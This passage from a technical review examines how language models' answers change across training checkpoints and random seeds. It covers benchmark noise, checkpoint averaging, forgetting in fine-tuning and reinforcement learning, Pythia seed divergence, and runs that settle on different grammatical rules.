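That range allows a rough estimate of how many answers changed. The expected range of 30 independent scores from a normal distribution is 4.1 standard deviations, so the standard deviation here would be about 0.4 points, or 4 questions on a test of 1,000. If the model answers each question correctly with some probability p, independently of the others, the variance of the number of right answers is the sum of p(1 − p) over the questions. The expected number of questions that differ in correctness between two checkpoints is the sum of 2p(1 − p), which is twice that variance.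 The variance here is 4² = 16, so about 32 questions would differ, or 3% of the test, not counting changes from one wrong answer to another.

Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 more models of this size, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores moved a lot between the last checkpoints also tended to give different scores to different runs. The noise of the final checkpoints explained 82% of the variance between benchmarks in noise from starting weights, 86% in noise from data order, and 95% in total variation over the whole run. The last checkpoints of one run can therefore be used to estimate how noisy a benchmark is between runs, without the expense of training more models.

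The correlations compare whole benchmarks, so they do not show that the same questions change in each case, or for the same reason. A benchmark with few questions, or one on which many answers have small margins, gives noisy scores whatever the source of variation. The definition of noise also strengthens the correlations. For both checkpoints and seeds, noise is the standard deviation divided by the average score, so a low average makes both kinds of noise look large.

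Much of the movement disappears when a continuous score replaces accuracy. Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte, the surprisal of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. For each score, they calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the largest difference between models trained on different data by the noise of the final checkpoints. On ARC Challenge the ratio rose from 6.6 with accuracy to 44.8 with bits per byte. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 1.9 to 88.6. Larger differences between the models may account for part of these gains, but the training curve for Minerva MATH also became visibly smoother. We would expect this if small changes in probability push answers with small margins back and forth across a threshold.

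### Averaging checkpoints and taking votes

Nishida and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the fluctuations. One averages the weights of the last 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 checkpoints into a single model. The other takes a vote among the same checkpoints' answers, for questions with a few fixed options. Both methods made the 13-billion-weight model's scores and individual answers steadier, and larger windows helped more. Averaging raised the mean scores more, while voting steadied individual answers more.

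Some of this improvement is automatic, because two neighbouring windows of 20 checkpoints share 19 of them. Their averages and vote results should therefore be similar even if the individual checkpoints vary widely. Comparing windows that share no checkpoints would be a stricter test. The last 20% of the largest model's run contains about 105 checkpoints, enough for five such windows.

Nishida and colleagues also give a proof that averaging weights cannot increase total variation. Let L(θ) be the score of a model with weights θ, and let θ̄ be the average of n checkpoints θ₁ to θₙ. The proof treats the score as a straight line near the average:

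L(θ̄) ≈ L(θᵢ) + (θ̄ − θᵢ) · ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the score, and the proof relies on it being about the same at all n checkpoints. When we add this equation over the checkpoints, the last terms sum to zero because they are deviations from an average. The score of the averaged model is therefore approximately the average of the n scores. Apart from effects at the two ends of the sequence, a moving average of scores cannot have larger steps, on average, than the scores themselves.

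The straight-line approximation requires a score that changes smoothly. Nishida and colleagues define L as an expected score over randomly sampled outputs, which changes smoothly, but the score of a single answer is either 0 or 1. Its gradient is zero except at the point where the score jumps, where the gradient is undefined. Applied literally to a single answer's score, the approximation implies that all n checkpoints have the same score, so it excludes the changes that averaging is meant to reduce.

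The conclusion can fail as well. Suppose that an answer's signed margin, positive when the answer is right, is exactly linear in the weights and takes these values at seven checkpoints:

1, 1, 5, −8, 5, 1, 1

The answer is wrong at one checkpoint, so two of the six transitions change the result and the total variation is 0.33. Averaging the weights in windows of three gives margins of 2.3, −0.7, 0.7, −0.7 and 2.3, so all four transitions change the result and the total variation is 1. A majority vote over the same windows is right every time, because the extreme checkpoint counts no more than any other.

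This counterexample depends on one extreme checkpoint, which should be rare, and the measured results suggest that averaging usually helps. The approximation is also more reasonable for accuracy over many questions, because many small jumps add up to a nearly smooth curve.

The proof for voting also relies on the claim that the expected score of a majority vote equals the average score of the voters, which is generally false. If five checkpoints are each independently right with probability 0.6, their majority is right with probability 0.68, but if each is right with probability 0.4, the majority's probability falls to 0.32. Because voting picks the answer the checkpoints give most often, it can also make a wrong answer more stable.

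Researchers can also average the checkpoints' scores instead of their weights. Heineman and colleagues tested how often small models rank two training datasets in the same order as larger ones do. When they scored each model by its average over 30 benchmarks, the rankings agreed for 68.9% of dataset pairs. Averaging the scores over the final checkpoints raised this to 71.3%.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, and one appeared to do better. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with one result per problem, and 3.5 after averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging would shrink purely random variation by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, so the observed factor of 2.1 suggests that most of the variation averages out. This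 variation may include random sampling of the answers as well as changes in the weights, and the comparison can't separate the two.

Wang also warns against reading too much into a steady training curve. Every point comes from the same questions, so the curve cannot show how the score would vary with other questions. On a test of 100 questions, a model with 50% accuracy could easily score five points higher or lower on a new set, even if its answers had stopped changing.

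### Forgotten answers in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments of Li and colleagues used three models of the Qwen2.5 family and 4,000 mathematics problems. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on written solutions, and separately through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Li and colleagues saved eight checkpoints in each run and decoded greedily. They call a question "ever correct" if at least one of the eight checkpoints answered it correctly. Their "temporal forgetting score" is

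forgetting score = share ever correct − final accuracy

Each cell of the table gives the final accuracy and then the forgetting score, in percent of all questions. The two add up to the share ever correct:

| Model and training | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 39.7 / 19.0 | 73.8 / 15.8 | 33.8 / 40.9 |
| 7B, SFT | 40.1 / 15.7 | 69.8 / 16.8 | 25.3 / 56.1 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 18.8 / 17.3 | 55.6 / 17.4 | 26.8 / 45.5 |
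| 1.5B, SFT | 11.0 / 15.0 | 36.2 / 29.8 | 13.1 / 52.0 |
| Math-7B, GRPO | 41.0 / 16.3 | 79.8 / 6.4 | 32.8 / 38.9 |
| Math-7B, SFT | 43.9 / 19.0 | 76.4 / 14.2 | 30.8 / 49.0 |

The abstract describes these forgetting scores, which range from 6.4% to 56.1%, as shares of the final errors, but the formula defines them as shares of all questions. Dividing each score by the model's final error rate gives the share of final errors, which ranges from 17% to 75%, so the abstract understates the result.

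Neither version shows how much ability the models lost, because the share ever correct can only grow as checkpoints are added. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, makes the problem clear. A model that guesses independently at each of eight checkpoints is right at least once with probability

1 − 0.75⁸ = 0.90

and right at the last checkpoint with probability 0.25. Its forgetting score would be 65%, although it never knew any of the answers. The six scores in the table are all lower than that, between 38.9% and 56.1%.

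Real checkpoints stay below the guessing baseline probably because neighbouring checkpoints often give the same answer. Some replies may also contain no valid option, which would explain why the 1.5B model ended at 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning, well below chance. If that model had an independent 13.1% chance of answering each question correctly at each checkpoint, it would answer 68% of the questions correctly at least once, close to the measured 65.1%. The GPQA scores alone are therefore no evidence of lost ability.

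OlympiadBench and MATH-500 are better evidence, because a guess is rarely the right answer to an open-ended mathematics problem. But the share of problems solved at one or more checkpoints also grows when a model solves some problems only part of the time. If a model has an independent 30% chance of solving a problem at each of eight checkpoints, it has a 94% chance of solving it at least once and a 70% chance of failing at the last checkpoint, even if its ability never declined.

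In a second experiment, Li and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem, either all from the last checkpoint or eight from each of the eight checkpoints. Spreading the attempts over the checkpoints raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by more than 19 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest. The gain was more than 13 points on the AMC, another contest, and more than 4 on the 2025 AIME.

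This suggests that the checkpoints really differ in which problems they can solve. Forgetting may not be the reason, because reinforcement learning can narrow the range of solutions a model produces, and earlier checkpoints may just give more varied answers. Taking all 64 answers from each earlier checkpoint in turn would help to test this.

### Comparing two moments only

Comparing only two models avoids the accumulation over checkpoints, as does van der Wal and colleagues' kappa between an earlier checkpoint and the last. Li and colleagues compared 13 published models before and after fine-tuning. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of questions answered correctly before fine-tuning but incorrectly after it ranged from 6.1% to 16.0% across the models. OpenR1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 42.5% to 56.6%, but its answers to 9.2% of the questions went from right to wrong.

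On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses still create apparent losses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate their share and subtract it:

expected losses from guessing = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

where a is the accuracy before training, b is the accuracy after it, and k is the number of options. The first factor estimates the share of questions that the model got right by luck, since a guesser is wrong k − 1 times for every lucky hit. The second is the overall error rate after training. For a model that only guesses among four options, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.75, or 19%, which is correct.

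The correction is too small when a model knows some of the answers. Suppose it knows half of them, the same half before and after training, and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is 62.5% both times. Guessing turns 9.4% of all questions from right to wrong, but the formula subtracts only 4.7%. It subtracts too little because it applies the average error rate to questions the model guessed before training, which are more likely than average to be answered wrongly afterwards.

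Even with this incomplete correction, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting across almost 30 combinations of model and training. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would have changed even if the weights had stayed the same.

### Repeated answers during reinforcement learning

Asking a model the same question several times at each training step measures its performance more finely than checking a single answer. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, with a model that answers questions about images. The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question, here eight, and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. When all eight are right, none scores above average, so the question contributes no gradient. Updates for other questions can then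 make the model's answers to this one worse without any immediate correction.

Qin and colleagues call a question "mastered" when all eight answers in its group are right. When they returned to mastered questions later in training, 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%) contained both right and wrong answers. An unchanged model could produce a similar rate. If its chance of answering a question correctly stayed at 97%, all eight answers would be right 78% of the time, and 22% of reviews would be mixed.

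A controlled comparison suggests that the decline is real. Training continued from one shared checkpoint, with the same mastered questions reviewed either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the unreviewed questions fell behind the reviewed ones in the share answered correctly 16 times out of 16. Sampling noise alone would not produce a gap that grows with the delay. However, the gap includes both any loss without review and the benefit of practice in the reviewed copy.

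In ordinary GRPO training, accuracy on the validation questions levelled off after about 100 steps, while the number of questions once solved but currently wrong kept rising. That number tends to rise with repeated testing, as does the share of questions ever answered correctly, so it is more informative to compare two training methods at the same stage. The models trained with each method had solved about 500 validation questions at some point. By the end, about 190 of these were wrong under ordinary training, compared with about 155 when training included regular reviews of mastered questions.

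The improvement was largest on questions that the original model had solved in 1 to 32 of 64 attempts. After ordinary training, 11.0% of these questions had no correct answers, compared with 6.8% after training with reviews. These losses therefore mainly affected questions that the model had answered unreliably from the start.

### Lost answers and lost ability

A model may also get an answer wrong because it fails to complete the task in the required form. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) re-tested a coding agent on tasks that it had stopped practising before step 350 of its reinforcement learning. Between steps 350 and 500, its average reward on one set of tasks fell from 0.952 to 0.851. Over the same period, the number of attempts that ended early or in an invalid format rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200, and each of these received a reward of −1. If the extra 25 attempts would otherwise have earned the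 earlier average, they account for about 0.04 of the 0.10 fall. The other 0.06 could be a loss of skill.

Networks often recover right answers that they lose during training. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of fine-tuned image classifiers, describes the forgetting of single examples as "a low-rate, high-recovery process, not a decay". For example, suppose that at each evaluation a right answer turns wrong with probability 0.02 and a wrong one turns right with probability 0.6. In the long run, the answer is wrong in about 3% of evaluations (0.02/(0.02 + 0.6)), and each lapse lasts less than two evaluations on average. If the last checkpoint falls in such a lapse, its wrong answer is a poor guide to what the network has learned. The study also found that how well a network retained an example was reproducible enough to treat as a property of the example, much as Chang and colleagues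 found for tokens.

An answer can also disappear while the knowledge behind it remains. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a narrower range of data changes a model's outputs quickly, while its internal representations deteriorate much more slowly as noise from the updates accumulates. After the outputs have changed but before the representations have deteriorated, a different prompt may still bring back the missing ability.

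### What single runs leave open about causes

Suppose a network answers a question right, wrong, right, right, wrong over five checkpoints. Noise could have moved a small margin back and forth across zero, or updates for other questions could have interfered twice. The replies marked wrong could have been in the wrong format, or the network could have switched between two rules that give different answers. We can't tell from this record alone which of these happened.

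Comparing answers to related questions might help distinguish these causes. If a network switched from "pick the metal object" to "pick the best conductor", its answers should change together on every question where the two rules disagree. Noise that affected each margin separately would produce scattered changes. The studies of single runs report totals for whole benchmarks or the histories of individual questions, but they do not test whether answers change together on the questions that separate two rules. Even a joint change would not show that the network had switched rules, because a shared feature could move the margins of many related questions at once without the network using either rule.

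The timing of a change is no better as evidence of its cause. Even if an answer changes shortly after the network processes a certain batch, any other batch since the previous checkpoint could have caused the change, and there may be a thousand of them.

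## How agreement falls and recovers across repeated runs

Repeating a training run with different random seeds helps separate changes common to all such runs from changes specific to one. In language models, runs first become more alike, then diverge sharply while each is still improving. They may later become more alike again, depending on model size and how similarity is measured.

### Four phases in the Pythia models

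Fehlauer and colleagues took five seeds of each model size in the PolyPythias collection, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They used checkpoints from step 0 to step 128,000, most of them twice as far into training as the one before. At each checkpoint they compared pairs of seeds on 4,662 tokens of text held back from training, and averaged the KL divergence between the seeds' predictions. The average went through four phases:

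| Steps | What the models output | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 16 | Nearly the same probability for every token | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Each token's overall frequency, whatever the context | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Predictions that begin to use the context | Rises sharply |
| From 2,000 | Predictions that use the context better | Falls slowly in larger models |

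The first phase may be flat because the learning rate is still tiny. In the second phase, the seeds converge because token frequencies are about the same whatever the starting weights or the order of the data. There is far more to learn from context, and at first each seed uses it differently. Chang and colleagues found a matching dip in the similarity between their runs.

Larger models recover agreement faster in the last phase. The smallest hardly recover at all, and their runs end training about as far apart as they were at step 0. The differences at the end come from what the models have learned rather than from random noise around a uniform guess, as they did at step 0.

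Broadly the same pattern appeared on BLiMP as on running text. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. MultiBERTs, a set of models that fill in masked words, also diverged sharply across seeds and then slowly reconverged. These models have no checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000, so nobody can check whether the two earlier phases occurred.

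At the largest size, 410 million weights, Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Van der Wal and colleagues identified seeds 3 and 4 of that model as outliers, with spikes in the training loss and sudden drops in accuracy. Seed 3 is in four of the ten possible pairs, so agreement between ordinary runs of that size may recover more than the average suggests.

### How models can improve while moving apart

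The loss of these models fell throughout the sharp divergence, so each seed was getting closer to the true distribution of text while getting further from the other seeds. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that after the words "The wire was made of", the next word is "copper", "steel" or "silver". Two models start with identical predictions that ignore the context, then learn something from it:

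| | Copper | Steel | Silver | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Both models, before | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Model A, after | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Model B, after | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.11 |

The last column is the KL divergence of the model from the true distribution, in natural-logarithm units. The expected cross-entropy loss is this number plus a constant, so both losses have fallen by 0.27. But the divergence between the two models has risen from 0 to 0.42, although both now choose "copper" and their churn is zero.

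Each model's error can be split into a shared part, which is the average of the two models' errors, and a part of its own, which is the remainder. At the start, both models' probabilities are wrong by −0.4, +0.2 and +0.2, so all of the error is shared. Afterwards, model A is wrong by −0.1, +0.2 and −0.1, and model B by −0.1, −0.1 and +0.2, so the shared part is −0.1, +0.05 and +0.05. Measured as a sum of squares, each model's total error has fallen from 0.24 to 0.06, while its own part has risen from 0 to 0.045.

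Models that make the same errors still agree with each other. During the sharp divergence, these shared errors must be shrinking faster than the errors specific to each model grow. Agreement recovers later only if the errors specific to each model shrink too, and in the smallest models they mostly don't.

### Rare tokens and content words

In the first two phases, the divergence was similar at every position in the text, as we would expect of models that ignore context. After that, it varied widely from one position to another, which the average over all tokens does not show.

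Fehlauer and colleagues grouped positions by the token that came next. When that token was frequent, predictions from runs with different seeds stayed fairly close. When it was rare, they diverged sharply and ended training further apart than they had started. Predictions diverged more for content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) than for function words such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions. At the largest model size, predictions for nouns ended at least as far apart as they were at step 0. The runs agreed more on verbs, especially simple forms such as the past tense.

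Most function words are frequent, so separating the two patterns required a regression that included both frequency and part of speech. In that regression, frequency still had a clear effect from about step 256 on. A likely reason is that a model trains on few examples of a rare word, so its predictions for that word depend more on the starting weights and the order of the training texts.

Agreement between seeds depended only partly on how predictable a token was. The seeds agreed strongly on tokens that the finished model predicted with near certainty. Among the rest, predictions diverged by similar amounts for tokens with a final surprisal of 1 bit and for those with more than 8 bits.

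These results are a problem for a rule such as "pick the metal object", which concerns content words like "copper" and "glass". Seeds that agree closely on average may still disagree on those words. However, the sample is only 4,662 tokens, and splitting it by frequency or part of speech makes some groups even smaller.

### What starts the recovery

The recovery begins at about the time induction heads form. An induction head is a component that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains A B C and later A B, the head uses the first A B to raise the probability of C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reports that they formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training in the models of a 2022 study. At the Pythia models' 2.1 million tokens per step, that would be between steps 1,200 and 2,400.

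Fehlauer and colleagues measured induction heads indirectly, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text when it has 400 preceding tokens instead of 50. This benefit rose around step 2,000, just as the seeds began to reconverge, and the researchers suggest that induction heads may stabilise training.

So far this is only a correlation, and the learning rate also stops rising and starts to decay at around step 2,000. The checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 are too far apart to show which change came first. Fehlauer and colleagues note that the three smallest models have the same learning rates but differ in how well their seeds agree, so the warm-up cannot be the only influence. It could still determine when the recovery starts.

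The match in timing at every model size also adds little evidence that induction heads are related to agreement. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that batch size and context length predict when the heads form, regardless of model size. All the Pythia models share both settings, so their heads should form at about the same step whether or not they are related to agreement.

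To test whether induction heads cause the recovery, a researcher has to change whether or when they form, because disabling them in a finished model would show only what they do at that checkpoint. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a suitable method, which masks part of the loss so that training doesn't reward copying an earlier pattern, and tests it on models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion weights. If models trained this way from several seeds still reconverged on schedule, induction heads could not be the cause. A milder test would change the context length, keep the same warm-up, and check whether the recovery and the heads' formation shift together.

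### Runs that settle on different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of the seed 0 run of the same model size. On two sets of school science questions, agreement peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there for the rest of training instead of recovering.

Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that agreement peaked early because all the models first chose the same wrong answer by default, perhaps whichever option contained the most common words. The peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge, since accuracy was only beginning to rise above chance. Kappa would not remove the effect of such a default, because it corrects only for how often each model picks each position, and the option with the most common words changes position between questions. Two models that always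 picked that option could have a kappa of 1 even if they ignored the questions completely.

Self-consistency, by contrast, rose to about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000, and then climbed until the end. It has to reach 1 at the last checkpoint, because that checkpoint is compared with itself. But the long climb before then suggests that the answers were still changing permanently, and that more of them reached their final form as training went on. If they had only been fluctuating around a settled state, self-consistency would have stayed level until shortly before the end.

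A run's checkpoints can come to agree with each other without agreeing any more with those of other runs. Suppose that all runs give the same answers to half of the questions, and that each run settles on fixed answers to the rest independently of the other runs. With four options per question, two runs agree on a quarter of the remaining questions by chance, so the kappa between them is 0.5. The late checkpoints of any single run, however, agree perfectly. Further training that only increases each run's confidence in its answers will not raise the kappa between runs.

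Models trained on the same sentences with different seeds can learn different grammar rules, so the settled differences between them are not necessarily arbitrary guesses. These differences also may not show up in average scores. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds of a language model on more than 3,000 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and experimental configuration. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one percentage point of accuracy where accuracy is well above chance.

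Runs also settle on different probabilities. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, used the same 10,000 texts to estimate the differences between runs and between checkpoints of one run, leaving out the two outlier seeds. At the end of training, the remaining seeds of the 410-million-weight model differed by about 0.1 bits per byte of text. Late checkpoints of one run, 1,000 steps apart, differed by only about 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte in models of this size and larger.

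The predictions of checkpoints further apart in training do not differ much more. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000 of the 410-million-weight model, the squared distance between the weights grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 1.1, while the divergence between the predictions grew only as the number of steps to the power 0.15. Making the gap ten times longer therefore multiplies the squared distance by 12.6 and the divergence by 1.4. Even if checkpoints 1,000 steps apart differed by 0.05 bits per byte, those 10,000 steps apart would differ by about 0.07, which is still less than the difference between two runs with different seeds. Much of the movement in the weights evidently has little effect on the output, as in the drift along directions that leave the loss unchanged.

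### Why the two measures differ on late recovery

Fehlauer and colleagues found that the larger models slowly reconverged after step 2,000, whereas inter-seed agreement in the same collection, measured by kappa, stayed flat after step 10,000. These results are compatible because kappa changes only when an answer changes. Suppose one run gives two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If these later become 0.55 and 0.45 in the first run and 0.45 and 0.55 in the second, the KL divergence falls from 0.34 to 0.02, but kappa stays the same because the runs still choose different options.

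The test material may also contribute. An average over running text includes many function words, on which models trained from different seeds agree well, while the answer to a science question usually depends on content words. However, KL divergence went through broadly the same phases on BLiMP's sentence pairs as on running text, so switching to a test does not by itself remove the pattern. BLiMP tests grammar, though, where agreement may be easier to reach than on questions of fact.

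The comparison is even harder for models below 410 million weights, because their accuracy on the multiple-choice tests fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000, which could offset any gain in agreement. Computing kappa and KL divergence from the same models' answers to the same questions would be the simplest way to find out how much each factor matters.

### A shared order of learning

Runs that end with different answers may still have learned in much the same order. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) showed this for image classifiers in *Let's Agree to Agree*. They trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, with different starting weights and batches. At most points in training, nearly all copies were right about a given image or nearly all were wrong. As accuracy improved, images that nearly all copies had got wrong became images that nearly all got right.

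To measure the order in which images were learned, they scored each image by the share of copies that classified it correctly, averaged over training, so images learned early scored high. The scores from two separate groups of 13 copies had a correlation of 0.99, but averaging over 13 copies removes much of the variation between them. If the copies vary independently around a common score, the correlation between two single copies would be about 0.88, which is still high.

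The order carried over to other kinds of network (0.87 for the much less accurate AlexNet), but it disappeared when the images had random labels and on some artificial data. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned another standard set of images in quite a different order. A shared order therefore seems to depend on both the networks and the structure of the data. The copies also agreed less on images that were less like the training images.

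Different language models also change in broadly the same order during training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared models' predictions with n-gram probabilities, which estimate the next word from only the last few words. The predictions came to resemble the frequencies of single words first, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. This happened in models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and in three architectures.

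In 18 models that they trained themselves for 4,000 steps, the log-probabilities of words correlated at 0.93 or more between runs at every step from 80 on, even across architectures. Such a high figure seems hard to square with a sharp divergence, but correlation leaves room for one. If surprisals vary between words with a standard deviation of 4 bits, say, then at a correlation of 0.93 two models' surprisals for the same word differ by

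4 × √(2 × (1 − 0.93)) ≈ 1.5 bits

on a typical word. One model then gives the word nearly three times the probability that the other does. Common words are more probable than rare ones in every model, which keeps the correlation high even while predictions in particular contexts move apart.

### Equal loss, different results on long texts

All of these comparisons use inputs broadly like the training data. Outside that range, runs that look interchangeable can differ far more. Akbar (2026), in *ATMA*, trained models of about 378 million weights on sequences of 2,048 tokens and then tested them on sequences of up to 256,000. Three runs used the same architecture, which has no explicit signal for the position of each token. Their losses per token, in natural-logarithm units (nats), were:

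| Hardware and examples processed at once | Loss at 2,000 tokens | Loss at 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| L40S processor, 16 | 2.8126 | 10.77 |
| L40S processor, 4 | 2.8128 | 9.90 |
| L4 processor, 4 | 2.8160 | 4.07 |

At the training length, each run gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 17 (a geometric mean). At 256,000 tokens, the best run gave it 1 in 59 and the worst 1 in 48,000. The worst run did hardly better than an untrained network in the same project, which began with a loss of 10.83, or about 1 in 50,000. The run with the slightly higher loss on short texts was by far the best on long ones.

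Akbar discovered the gap by accident when moving the project to new hardware, and its cause is unknown. Newer and older versions of the evaluation software gave the same scores, which shows the difference lies in the trained weights. Both L40S runs were poor, so batch size alone cannot explain the gap. But the runs had no recorded common seed and only one used the L4, so starting weights, data order and hardware arithmetic could each have contributed.

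In a separate set of Akbar's runs, all on one type of hardware, models with nearly equal loss on short texts had very different losses on long ones. Across 20 shorter runs on L4 processors, again without position signals, the short-text validation loss lay between 3.20 and 3.23, but the loss at 64,000 tokens on a stream of joined validation texts ranged from 4.36 to 12.48. These runs used different training settings, so random variation may not explain the range.

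## Experiments with two rules that fit the same training data

Akbar's runs did equally well on short texts but varied widely on long ones, and nobody knows what they had learned differently. Such differences are easier to study in artificial tasks, where a researcher can write training data that two known rules fit equally well, then test the network on inputs where the rules give different answers.

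Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models on data that fit two rules, using 50 random seeds per dataset. They published the work as *Sometimes I am a Tree* and revised it in 2025 as *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs*. Every run gave perfect answers on inputs like its training data. On inputs unlike the training data, some runs settled on one rule, some on the other, and the rest kept changing.

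### Which verb moves to the front

In the main task, the network turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

Two rules produce this question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the statement. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which depends on how the sentence is built. Here both rules move "does", but they give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

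| Rule | Auxiliary it moves | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | doesn't | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |
| Hierarchical | does | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

This statement is center-embedded, meaning a clause ("who doesn't sing") interrupts the main clause. In a right-branching statement, such as the one about the dogs, any extra clause comes at the end. The training questions all come from statements without an interrupting clause, where the main auxiliary comes first. Both rules therefore give the same answer, and the loss on that answer can't favour either rule.

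Researchers also train the networks to copy statements. These statements can be center-embedded, because copying involves no choice between the rules. Researchers can therefore vary how many center-embedded sentences a network processes without training it to turn any of them into questions.

The out-of-distribution test uses 10,000 center-embedded statements and scores only the first word of each question. A network that follows the linear rule scores 0%, and one that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%. Guessing among the four auxiliaries ("do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't") gives 25%, so a score of 0% is as good a sign of a rule as a score of 100%.

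Earlier researchers had concluded that transformers, the networks behind most language models, fail this test. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) traced much of the failure to stopping training too early. When in-distribution accuracy levelled off, average out-of-distribution accuracy over ten seeds was still below 40%, and it more than doubled with further training. The researchers named this delayed change structural grokking and found it most often in networks of intermediate depth. However, they counted a run as successful once its accuracy crossed 80%, which by itself does not show that accuracy stayed above that level.

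### How the copied sentences affect the rule

Qin and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with a vocabulary of 72 words for 300,000 steps, with a steadily falling learning rate. They saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. Most of their datasets combined 50,000 questions with 50,000 statements to copy, and they varied the share of copied statements that were center-embedded. The in-distribution accuracy and the training loss were steady and nearly identical across seeds. The out-of-distribution results depended on the copied statements:

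| Copied statements | Out-of-distribution result |
|---|---|
| All right-branching | About 25%, so neither rule |
| 99% right-branching, 1% center-embedded | 0% in most runs, so the linear rule |
| More even mixtures | Some runs at 0%, some at 100%, many unstable |
| All center-embedded | Mostly the hierarchical rule |

The first two rows differ by only 500 center-embedded statements. Without them, the networks didn't even apply the linear rule to such sentences, although that rule fits every training question. At the other extreme, replacing 1% of the center-embedded statements with right-branching ones made the hierarchical rule much less likely.

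Qin and colleagues suggest that copying statements affects how the networks form questions because the networks learn to predict every word, including those of the original statement. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the choice of "does" over "do" depends on "unicorn", several words earlier. A network that tracks the main subject already has much of what it needs to apply the hierarchical rule. In right-branching statements, the subject usually stands next to its verb, so neighbouring words are enough to choose the verb's form.

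Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*. They compared five training objectives, and only predicting every word of the text consistently led networks to the hierarchical rule across their tasks. Networks trained to predict only the output usually did much worse.

A second task gave similar results without any copying. The network puts the verb of "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. The linear rule matches the verb to the nearest noun and gives "smile", while the hierarchical rule matches it to the subject and gives "smiles". When 5% of the training sentences were center-embedded, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching test sentences. When the share rose to 50%, most seeds followed the hierarchical rule on both kinds of sentence.

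### Runs that commit and runs that oscillate

Qin and colleagues measured instability as the total variation of out-of-distribution accuracy over the whole run. They trained 50 seeds on each of five mixtures of copied statements. All the stable runs ended with accuracy near 0% or 100%. The other runs oscillated, and the less stable a run was, the further its final accuracy tended to be from both extremes. When 10% of the copied statements were right-branching, the stable runs split into two groups, one for each rule. Two networks trained on the same sentences could therefore give opposite answers to nearly every test question, depending on the seed.

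A run that is stable in this sense may still have changed rules once. With 150 checkpoints, a single rise from 0% to 100% adds only 1/150, or 0.67 percentage points, to the total variation. On the original dataset, every run was at 0% when its training loss had converged, and some later reached 100%. In those runs, the linear rule's fidelity on the test statements would have fallen from almost perfect to almost zero.

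The swings in the unstable runs are so large that many answers must have changed together. If each answer were independently right or wrong with equal probability, accuracy on the 10,000 statements would change by only about 0.6 percentage points between checkpoints. Some runs kept swinging as the learning rate decayed, so noise at a fixed learning rate can't fully explain the swings.

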